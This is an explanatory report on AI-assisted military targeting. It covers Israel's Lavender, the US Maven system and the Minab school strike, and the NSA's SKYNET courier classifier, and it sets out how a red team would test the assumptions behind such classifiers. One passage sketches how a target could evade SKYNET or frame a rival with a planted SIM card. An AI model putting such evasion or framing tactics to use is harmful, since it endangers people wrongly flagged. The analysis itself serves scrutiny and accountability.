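| Proxy features | Unit 8200's developers, then the algorithm | Probably Palantir, other contractors and the Pentagon's Maven office | Lavender's full list and weights, and what makes Maven recommend one site over another |
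| Threshold | Apparently the AI centre, with changes during the war | No public account | The values, who could change them, and whether anybody recorded the changes |
| Tolerated error | "The army", after a sample check by intelligence staff | Commanders judge each target, and the NGA tests some models for accuracy | Who signed the Israeli approval, and whether either military has a maximum error rate |

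Lawyers don't have their own row because they mostly get involved after all four choices have been made. Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each proposed target before it entered Israel's target bank. A lawyer in that role reads a file on one man. If the file lists him as an operative because a developer defined the word loosely, the lawyer has no particular reason to ask about the definition.

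### Two weeks into the war

The army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when it approved the system's use across the board because of the 90 percent check. From then on, +972's sources said, officers were essentially to treat a nomination as an order and were not required to look at the raw intelligence behind it. The army could have accepted an error rate and still kept the examination that might have caught the errors.

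The sources do not name the person who gave the approval. His position matters because an intelligence chief responsible for the quality of the list would have had some reason to hesitate over one wrong name in ten, while a commander short of targets would have had reason to accept it. B. remembered the pressure as constant: "Bring us more targets."

That pressure existed before the war. Sariel wrote in his book that human staff were a "bottleneck" in the production of targets. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, boasted in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine, once activated, produced 100 a day. At the old rate, the officer and the lawyer who validated targets had about a week for each. At the new rate, one such pair working 12 hours a day would have about seven minutes. To keep spending about a week on each target,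 the army would need roughly 700 times as many pairs.

The United States has also run short of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays a report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Washington by July that his list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Nobody has reported that CENTCOM then relaxed its standards, but B. says the Israeli army did so when it was short of targets.

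According to the Post, someone in Israel also relaxed the rule on evidence at the start of the war, reducing the pieces of human-derived intelligence required for a Lavender nomination from two to one. One person familiar with the work defended this cut "because it's war" and objected only that, later, "they sometimes cut all the work." Another told the newspaper that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male. This supports what +972 had reported eight months earlier, although some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

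The IDF reject this picture. They told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim their use of AI endangers lives, and that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". An Israeli intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the IDF Spokesperson denied to +972 that the army used AI to incriminate anybody. These replies concern the approval of individual targets. Such sign-off is compatible with the sources' account, since B. also approved each target, in about 20 seconds. The dispute is over how much evidence the officer needed before signing, and a copy of the order that changed the rule would do much to settle it.

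### Objections inside Unit 8200

Officers in the unit had doubted its machine-learning tools for years before the war, according to the Post. Their doubts sometimes led to formal tests. Besides the audit that found Arabic tools were missing slang, another found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. That was a good test because it compared the software with the people it was replacing. The Post does not report what the unit did with the results. The Arabic specialists the unit cut would have been the natural choice to repeat the audits.

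Three people said that Sariel and other intelligence leaders also removed several leaders whom they considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Former commanders complained of a "religious attitude toward AI". People who lose their posts after a disagreement are not neutral witnesses, and any new commander with a plan will replace some of those who oppose it. Nobody has shown that any officer lost his job for reporting a specific error. Even so, a junior analyst who watched sceptics leave would probably hesitate to write a critical memo.

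Junior analysts could once bypass an immediate boss and warn senior commanders directly, but two former military leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They cited an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders before October 7. Her warning concerned an attack on Israel, not a bad nomination, but an analyst who thought the training labels were wrong would have needed the same access to senior commanders.

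Senior commanders had little chance of spotting the problem because the reports they received did not separate algorithmic findings from human ones. An analyst could click on a prediction and see the information behind it, but a commander who distrusted the software could not have known which findings to question.

The Post describes an objection from a soldier whose unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, a light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier thought this method was far too simple because it left out children without phones and phones that were switched off or out of power.

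The soldier was right to worry. If 1,600 of a district's usual 4,000 residents remain, the true figure is 40 percent. But if only 900 of them have a working phone, the software shows 22.5 percent and the light turns green. A building crowded with displaced families could also pass because the streets around it had emptied. The soldier said that telephoning the residents would have been slower but more accurate. The Post does not say who chose 25 percent, or whether the soldier complained to anyone who could change it.

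The testimony about Lavender's labels has the same gap. The source who worked with the data science team said he "was bothered" that the training data included civil defence workers, but he did not say whether he had told the team's commander or what answer he got. His objection became public through a magazine. Speaking to journalists is risky because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

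Some objections worked. The officer who told the Associated Press about the exam list and the mistranslated word for "payment" caught both errors himself. Each time, he could show that a single document was wrong. Someone who objects to a definition or formula that applies to thousands of files usually can't show which deaths it will cause. Journalists may also hear more about failed objections than successful ones, since an officer whose complaint led to a better label has less reason to talk, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often the unit listened.

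### A school with a military label

The clearest American case involves a building, the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Cruise missiles hit it on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. After the first explosion, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, Just Security reports. A second missile then hit that room, according to the same report. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles and 157 dead, 123 of them children. Just Security counts three missiles, and Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

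The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The school had an online presence for years. The DIA still classified the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that classification to prepare the strike coordinates.

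This label could do harm even if no classifier had learned from it, because it was an entry in a target database and could lead directly to a nomination. It was probably correct when somebody first assigned it, like the label of a fighter who later opens a shop.

The military's filing system may have made the label hard to correct. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a newsletter article from In dolos, assumes that the whole compound had a single entry in the Modernized Intelligence Database (MIDB), the central list of potential targets worldwide. If so, the school had no entry of its own but lay inside the outline of a correctly classified base, and fixing the mistake would have meant splitting the entry in two.

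An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, the MIDB, and commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

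Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and entrances were at least three years old by then. If both accounts are right, the military's picture already showed the school, and either nobody looked at it closely or nobody compared it with an older one.

Newser relates another account of the label, in which people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the military had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. A new satellite picture would not necessarily have revealed that mix-up. Most later reporting supports the explanation that the entry was outdated, but the two errors could have occurred together.

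### The warnings before the strike

CENTCOM had at least two late opportunities to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency". They said this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab, which relays their account in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), asked CENTCOM for comment and received no answer.

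The other opportunity was target vetting, a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it ordered vetting for Minab.

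The 2019 note and the alerts failed for different reasons. The note never reached command, so nobody there could have acted on it. If CNN's sources are right, people with authority did receive the alerts and chose to proceed. Better-connected databases would have helped with the note but would not, by themselves, have made a hurried officer stop at an alert. Military lawyers were also badly placed to catch the error. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed it.

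### Human error or reliance on AI

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who compiled the target list. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which analysts choose long in advance, from a list the military had built up over decades. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The newsletter writer dolos also doubts that AI caused the mistake.

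A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the officials' account as a chain of failures that included the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

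Much of this is compatible. The false classification was a human error that predated Maven, but a recommendation from Maven could have made the old record look better supported than it was. If Maven took the site from the existing list and ranked it highly, the ranking added no new evidence that the building was military. A targeting officer who treated the recommendation as independent evidence would have counted the DIA's entry twice. Just Security similarly warns that AI may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan.

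It is harder to judge whether a slower process would have saved the school. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without time pressure and had missed or ignored the change each time, which counts against blaming speed alone. But the claim that officials bypassed alerts for expediency suggests that time mattered on this occasion. The hurry may have come from the war plan rather than the software. It is plausible that reliance on AI contributed, but the evidence for this comes from anonymous descriptions of a review that the public cannot read.

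Accounts also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did when the military used it inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say it scans and summarises documents. His version seems a little more likely, because it comes from people familiar with the campaign, while The Decoder was repeating earlier reports. Neither account shows that Claude handled the Minab file.

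Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. Minab fits his description. A key assumptions check is meant to test premises like the one that the building still belonged to the base, which had once been true but was false by the day of the strike.

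### What changed in Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has added more publicly available information, of the kind that might have revealed the school's online presence, and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

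These changes are sensible and address the error that happened. But the target-development platform reportedly had alerts before the strike too. More alerts will help only if somebody must resolve them before the target can go forward, and nobody has said whether CENTCOM now requires that.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a clinic on the site of an old barracks, the official record still lists a barracks until a person changes the entry. Anyone who consults that record through another program may never see the flag, which was also the problem with the analyst's note in 2019.

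The limit is sensible because a mistake that Maven wrote into the database could later be taken as confirmation, as can happen when developers reuse a nomination as a training label. It is safer for a person to accept or reject each correction. The DIA would need enough staff to do this quickly, and its record at Minab is not encouraging. When Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws and the late replacement, a DIA spokesperson referred to the thorough analysis done by its assigned analysts.

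Experienced people may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The unpublished findings

The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab. A preliminary inquiry had concluded by March 2026 that American forces were probably responsible, but people briefed on it said it had not yet established why CENTCOM used outdated information or who failed to verify it, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The White House replied that the investigation was continuing. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, but the school was hit by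 a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

On May 19, Cooper said that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, and in October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor. On December 6, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reported that a lawsuit had been filed.

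One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, so the delay is hard to explain by difficulty in establishing the facts. Working out who was responsible may take longer, because the duty to verify fell on so many people.

The legal consequences depend on that question. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security doubts that a prosecutor could prove this, since a war crime requires intent and an outdated database entry suggests a mistake. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. But a prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a specific person, and the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, which excludes a civilian DIA analyst who left the entry unchanged or an engineer at Palantir.

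## How would a red team run the check on a real classifier?

Almost no test results for Lavender are public, but the NSA's own evaluation of SKYNET is. The evaluation, a 20-slide presentation titled *SKYNET* and dated June 5, 2012, describes how analysts searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. It covers the training examples, the features and the error rates, which is enough for a red team to try a key assumptions check.

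### Seven phones and 55 million others

The analysts started with seven "selectors" that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. A selector is a phone identifier, here a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. To find other phones that "behave similarly", the analysts scored about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

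They computed 80 features for each phone from records of calls and locations, not from what anyone said. They included the number of cell towers a phone had used because the known couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces, lists other suspicious behaviour, including receiving calls but never making them, swapping SIM cards often and taking overnight trips. One sample query searches for people who have travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month.

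To test the method, the analysts left out one of the seven couriers at a time. They trained the software on the other six and a random sample of phone users, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random users.

Their first version averaged the couriers' features and scored every phone by its distance from that average. When set to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the random users. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. When it found half of the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random users. Adding more training examples reduced that to 0.008 percent.

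### The line and the four premises

A red team first writes down the analytic line, meaning the main conclusion the analysis supports. The NSA's analysts never stated theirs outright, and on their closing slide they claim only to be "on the right track". But anyone who wanted to act on the scores would need a line like this: the highest-scoring phones probably belong to al-Qaeda couriers.

That line rests on four assumptions:

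1. The seven known couriers represent all couriers.
2. Random phone users are not couriers.
3. Travel and calling habits mark a courier.
4. Missing half of the couriers is acceptable.

The second assumption does very little harm here. If 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 0.2 of them on average. The same assumption would do much more harm in a territory where 3 percent of people are members of an armed group, because the sample would then include about 3,000 members labelled as innocent.

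The first assumption is much weaker. The seven selectors may belong to fewer than seven people, since one courier can carry two phones. If so, hiding one of his phones while training on the other is not a fair test. Seven is also too few to measure a miss rate. If the software found four of the seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18 to 90 percent. That interval assumes the seven are a random sample of couriers, which they probably are not, because the NSA had already caught them using phones.

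Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) explain in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that the third assumption is riskier when an algorithm has many features and few examples, because the more features it has, the more likely it is to find one that fits the known cases by accident. Suppose, as a simplification, that the 80 features were independent yes-or-no traits, each true of half the population. All seven couriers would then match on about one of the 80 by chance, and the algorithm could not tell that trait from a real sign.

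Likeness also becomes harder to define when there are many features. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, show this for physical systems such as the weather. The chance that a system is within a small distance ε of a given state, in each of D dimensions, is proportional to ε^D. With ten independent dimensions and a margin of 5 percent, ε^D is about one in ten trillion. Phone habits are correlated, so 80 features amount to far fewer than 80 independent dimensions, but hardly anyone will resemble a courier in every respect. The algorithm has to identify which features matter from seven examples.

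Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on which half of the network the software misses. ZME Science reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued that such a model will completely miss terrorists who differ statistically from the ones used to train it. The terrorists it misses may well be the careful ones. A 50 percent miss rate would be tolerable if the software found a representative half of the network, but much less so if it kept finding the couriers who were bad at hiding.

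### From a rate to a list

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, applied to the 55 million phones the NSA scored, gives about 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008 percent gives 4,400. For the lower rate, some press reports gave 15,000, which is roughly 0.008 percent of Pakistan's whole population rather than of the phones scored. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts that population at about 182 million. The 99,000 and 4,400 totals count phones rather than people, so a man with two flagged SIM cards is counted twice.

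The 4,400 is a rough estimate. A rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 random users means the analysts saw about eight false alarms, and a count that small is consistent with a true total from about 1,900 to 8,700.

Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. If 100 of the selectors belonged to couriers and the software found half of them, then by the usual formula for precision:

- at 0.18 percent, precision = 50 ÷ (50 + 99,000) ≈ 0.05 percent, or one courier in about 2,000 nominations;
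- at 0.008 percent, precision = 50 ÷ (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1 percent, or one in about 90.

Hosni and Vulpiani note that a false positive rate of 0.008 percent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)*, a logician's note in The Reasoner (2016), accuses the NSA of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare the target is. That seems unfair to the analysts. They labelled their false alarm rate correctly and never claimed that 99.992 percent of their nominations were right. They also looked mainly at the 500 highest scorers, a much stricter cut than the one that produces 4,400 false alarms. The risk is that later readers of the slides will commit the fallacy. Even if all 100 couriers had made the top 500, four in five phones on that list would have belonged to somebody else.

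### Two circular measurements

The drop from 0.18 to 0.008 percent was the analysts' best result, and a red team should closely examine how they got it. To find more examples, they searched reports in Anchory, an NSA database, for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports, and kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

But travel was one of the things they were testing. This filter excluded any courier who stayed in one city and handed letters to his neighbour. The software was then trained on a larger set of "couriers" who all travelled in ways that analysts found interesting, so it became better at recognising people who travel that way. A phone number in a report that mentions a courier could also belong to someone else, such as his brother or a man the report clears.

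How much this distorts the result depends on the test set, which the slides leave unclear. If the added numbers were among the couriers the software had to find, the improvement is close to meaningless. If the test still used only the original seven, the software did get better at finding those seven, but the test didn't show whether it could find other kinds of couriers.

Mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse when the analysts added the new examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages 1 divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so it rewards putting couriers at the very top. The analysts' closing slide gives the second model's low false alarm rate alongside a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", which matches the first model's. This is probably carelessness, but a commander who saw only that slide would have thought a single model achieved both results.

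The second circularity is in how the analysts judged success across all 55 million phones. They counted how many of the top 500 the NSA had already "tasked", or put under surveillance. They found 21, against 0.64 expected by chance, and called this "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the wild.

The count does show that the ranking was not random. But the figure expected by chance implies that the NSA had tasked about 1.3 in every thousand selectors, or some 70,000 if that rate holds for all 55 million. Very few of those could have been couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the top-hits list included officers of Pakistan's intelligence service. So the count measured whether the software's picks matched the NSA's earlier suspicions, which often came from the same sort of phone data.

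The first model had put 5 tasked selectors in the top 500, so the added examples seem to have helped a lot here too. But those examples came from NSA reports, and the agency had probably tasked many of them already. If the analysts left them in the ranking, some of the 21 may have ranked high only because the software was trained on them.

### A journalist among the top scorers

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and later sued the US government. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either.

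He already had a number on a US terrorist watch list, so SKYNET did not discover him. The analysts apparently took his high score as a sign that the method worked. Someone who checked the result only against the watch list would have agreed, because he was on it.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) pointed out that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militant groups. A reporter who does that will travel to the same towns as a courier and talk to some of the same people. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that Zaidan certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense, and that call records probably cannot show which sense applies.

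Zaidan's score made some sense as a lead for surveillance, but it would have been worthless as a reason to kill him. Following a man who meets bin Laden might lead to bin Laden, whatever one thinks of spying on the press. Bin Laden worried in a 2010 letter that someone might track journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan".

### What the critics got right

Ball's best-known criticism was that the NSA's assessment of the model's fit was "completely bullshit" if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains that the analysts hid each courier before testing, so the criticism does not apply to the couriers. But the slides do not make clear whether the analysts also hid the 100,000 random users. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples. If the analysts trained and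 tested on the same random users, the software would have correctly classified most of them as "not a courier", and the measured false alarm rate would be far too low.

Ball was more measured with SC Magazine. He called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Everything in the slides supports that criticism.

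The reply to the critics is that no leaked document shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* relays this objection from Martin Robbins of the Guardian, and calls it much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources of intelligence. The second presentation supports that reading, because it lists the courier models as one building block among many and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it uses the results. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not say that the metadata came through this classifier.

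The reply is a good answer to claims that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people, but it does not show that the analytic line is sound. One courier in 90 might have been a decent result if analysts wanted leads for further surveillance. A red team therefore has to write the intended use next to the line, and treat a new use as a new line that needs its own check.

### When nobody is trying to fool the software

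In the AI industry, "red-teaming" usually means attacking a model to see how an adversary could make it misbehave. A team attacking SKYNET would ask how a courier could lower his score, perhaps by making a few outgoing calls a day and leaving his phone at home when he travels. It might also ask whether someone could frame a rival by putting a courier's SIM card in the rival's phone.

Those questions are useful, but they would not have revealed the problem in Zaidan's case, because he was doing his job and not trying to fool anybody. In a key assumptions check, the red team asks whether the software would nominate the wrong people when everyone behaves normally. A model that resists every known trick can still fail that check.

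An attack team needs engineers who know how to manipulate inputs, while a team checking assumptions also needs someone who knows how a Pakistani reporter spends the week and someone who knows how the law defines a combatant.

The team can attach a test to each assumption behind any classifier that nominates targets. Before running a test, it should write down what result would count as a failure. The NSA's analysts might have read the Zaidan slide differently if they had agreed in advance that a journalist at the top of the list would count as a failure.

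### Relabelling the examples blind

The red team first runs a blind relabelling test, in which two analysts, each working alone from the same written definition, relabel a random sample of "member" files. The same test could settle the dispute over Lavender's training labels.

The team should mix in about as many files on people who are not members, because an analyst who reads almost nothing but "member" files may approve the clerks along with the fighters. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined a similar bias in an experiment where students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancer, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells. When 90 percent showed cancer, they wrongly called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous.

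Hiring more analysts might not help. In both of those extreme conditions, a majority vote of seven students did worse than the average student, because the students were all biased in the same direction. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by giving labellers feedback on a balanced mix of images and by asking them for probabilities instead of a yes or no. A red team could easily do both.

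It should also be careful about how it reports agreement. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026), two people who checked labels independently agreed 93 percent of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa and the 93 percent agreement imply that chance alone would have produced about 82 percent agreement. An official who reports "93 percent agreement" without the kappa makes the labels sound more reliable than they are.

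If the two analysts disagree often, the definition is probably too vague to train on. If they agree with each other but not with the original label, the label is probably wrong. For SKYNET, the analysts would have had to read each report that mentioned a courier and ask whose phone number it contained.

### Testing people whose work looks suspicious

The second test checks how often the software flags civilians who behave like the target. A random sample contains too few of them to show this. Suppose 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to reporters who cover militant groups. A sample of 100,000 would include about two of them, so even if the software flagged every such reporter in Pakistan, the measured false alarm rate would rise by only 0.002 percentage points.

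The team should instead assemble a separate test set of journalists, medics, aid workers and police officers, and report the false alarm rate for each profession. If the software flags none of 300 journalists, the false alarm rate for journalists is probably below 1 percent. If it flags 30 of them, the rate for journalists is about 10 percent, even though the overall rate is 0.008 percent.

The NSA's analysts saw a milder version of this. Their first detector performed "much worse" when they compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, a group harder to distinguish from couriers.

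A drawback of this test is that it requires a military to hold the phone records of several hundred reporters and doctors, labeled by profession. Using volunteers would be better than collecting the records secretly. The team should delete the records afterwards, since a list of journalists whose records resemble those of militants could do harm if the wrong people obtained it.

### Removing one feature at a time

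To test the proxies, the developers remove one feature, retrain the classifier and compare the new list with the old one. If dropping "incoming calls only" removes a third of the names, those nominations depend on a habit that may just mean a person can't afford phone credit. The red team can then look up how common the habit is among ordinary people.

Removing one feature at a time can mislead when features overlap. A classifier that loses "swaps SIM cards" may rely on "swaps handsets" instead and produce nearly the same list, so the team should also remove related features as a group. For SKYNET, the obvious group is the travel features. If the software could not find the hidden couriers without them, the "interesting" filter would look even more suspect.

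A related test checks whether seven examples are enough to support any conclusion. The team picks seven random people who travel a lot, labels them "couriers" and repeats the whole procedure. If the software finds the hidden one about as easily as it found real couriers, then the 0.18 percent figure measured how easily it recognises frequent travellers.

### Sweeping the threshold

Nobody knows the base rate, so the team should calculate precision for every value an informed person might defend. This table does so for SKYNET, using the reported 50 percent miss rate for the first two columns of results. The last column shows the best precision the top 500 could reach.

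| Real couriers' phones among 55 million | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% | Upper limit for the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% | 100% |

At a false positive rate of 0.008 percent, most nominations would be correct only if there were more than about 8,800 couriers. A secret organisation that uses couriers to avoid attention is unlikely to have that many.

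The sweep can also show that a test was too small. If the software found half of 100 couriers among 55 million phones, it could raise no more than five or six false alarms and still reach 90 percent precision. That rate is about one in ten million, which a sample of 100,000 random users cannot confirm. The analysts would have had to test some 30 million users and see no false alarms.

The team should report counts as well as rates. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes software that looks for intruders mapping a company's network. The security experts who would use it asked for less than one false alarm per customer per day. At the strictest threshold, the software's false positive rate was 1 percent, far higher than SKYNET's 0.008 percent, but each customer got a false alarm only about once every six days.

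### Later data and repeat checks

The last test uses data from after the training period. The developers freeze the classifier, score the population and lock the scores away. Months later, the red team compares the scores with evidence that has emerged since, such as arrests, captured documents or proof that a man was somewhere else. Verhelst and colleagues warn that accuracy on a training set is often much higher than accuracy on the whole population, and that no formula yet predicts the gap.

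The CIA had used phone patterns to track the courier who led it to bin Laden, whom American forces killed in May 2011. That gave other couriers a reason to change their habits before the NSA's analysts wrote their slides. A model trained on couriers' behaviour before that date might have relied on patterns that couriers no longer showed.

This test works only if somebody learns the right answers. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), a national security blog post, argues that American agencies often did not know whom their drones had killed and dismissed many of the dead as "military aged males". If so, the NSA would almost never have heard that a nomination was wrong. The post infers this from how the strikes worked and has no inside evidence about SKYNET. A red team could settle the question by asking for a list of corrected errors, and an empty list would be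 a bad sign.

Any of these results can become outdated, so the team should also agree on which events will trigger a repeat. It doesn't need to rerun everything each time.

| Event | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| Analysts add training examples from a new source | Blind relabelling |
| Reviewers find a journalist or medic among the nominations | The test set for that profession |
| Civilians flee, or the rules for buying SIM cards change | Feature removal and later data |
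| Somebody lowers the threshold or scores a new population | The threshold sweep |
| A commander wants to use surveillance leads as targets | All of them |

The NSA's analysts presented one of these triggers in their slides. On the slide after the one about Zaidan, they wrote that the results had led them to believe they were on the right track.

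## Does structured challenge change decisions?

Finding a faulty assumption is not enough to change a decision. The NSA's analysts saw a journalist at the top of their list and found the result encouraging. Intelligence agencies teach the key assumptions check hoping that a set procedure will make analysts take such evidence seriously, but they have rarely tested whether it does.

### RAND's pilot evaluation

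*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) describes a pilot evaluation for RAND, an American research institute. The researchers interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 finished intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen of the papers visibly used a structured technique, including 6 of 29 long CIA assessments.

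Only one of the papers Artner and colleagues reviewed was built around a key assumptions check. It identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and looked for signs that an assumption had once been true but no longer was. Artner and colleagues thought this would be more useful to specialists than to a senior official who wanted a single forecast. They also found that a National Intelligence Council paper relied on a crucial assumption open to challenge, and thought an explicit check would have improved it.

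The reviewers judged that papers using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from conclusions more clearly. This is weak evidence that the techniques work, because the reviewers didn't examine whether any paper turned out to be right. The analysts also chose whether to use a technique, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. The papers that used techniques were mainly about how events might develop, while a man's membership in an armed wing is a question about the present.

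The paper's main criticism was that hardly anyone had tested these techniques. None of the agencies asked in 2014 routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis, and the few older experiments had mixed results. In a 2000 experiment, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy on one of two tasks and had little effect on the other. In a 2004 experiment, a technique for comparing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence.

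Later work has added little on the key assumptions check itself. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that people given a structured method for defining questions were more accurate on a surveillance and reconnaissance task. Borg (2022), in *Reduced analytic uncertainty*, found that analysts who used several techniques together felt their work had become more rigorous, even years after their training, but this doesn't show that they were right more often. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining structured techniques with forecasting methods, which could help because agencies can check numerical forecasts against outcomes.

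### How a check could make judgment worse

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that a structured technique might do harm, partly because most biases have an opposite. A technique that makes overconfident analysts doubt themselves will make underconfident analysts even less confident. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* cites an earlier finding that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident.

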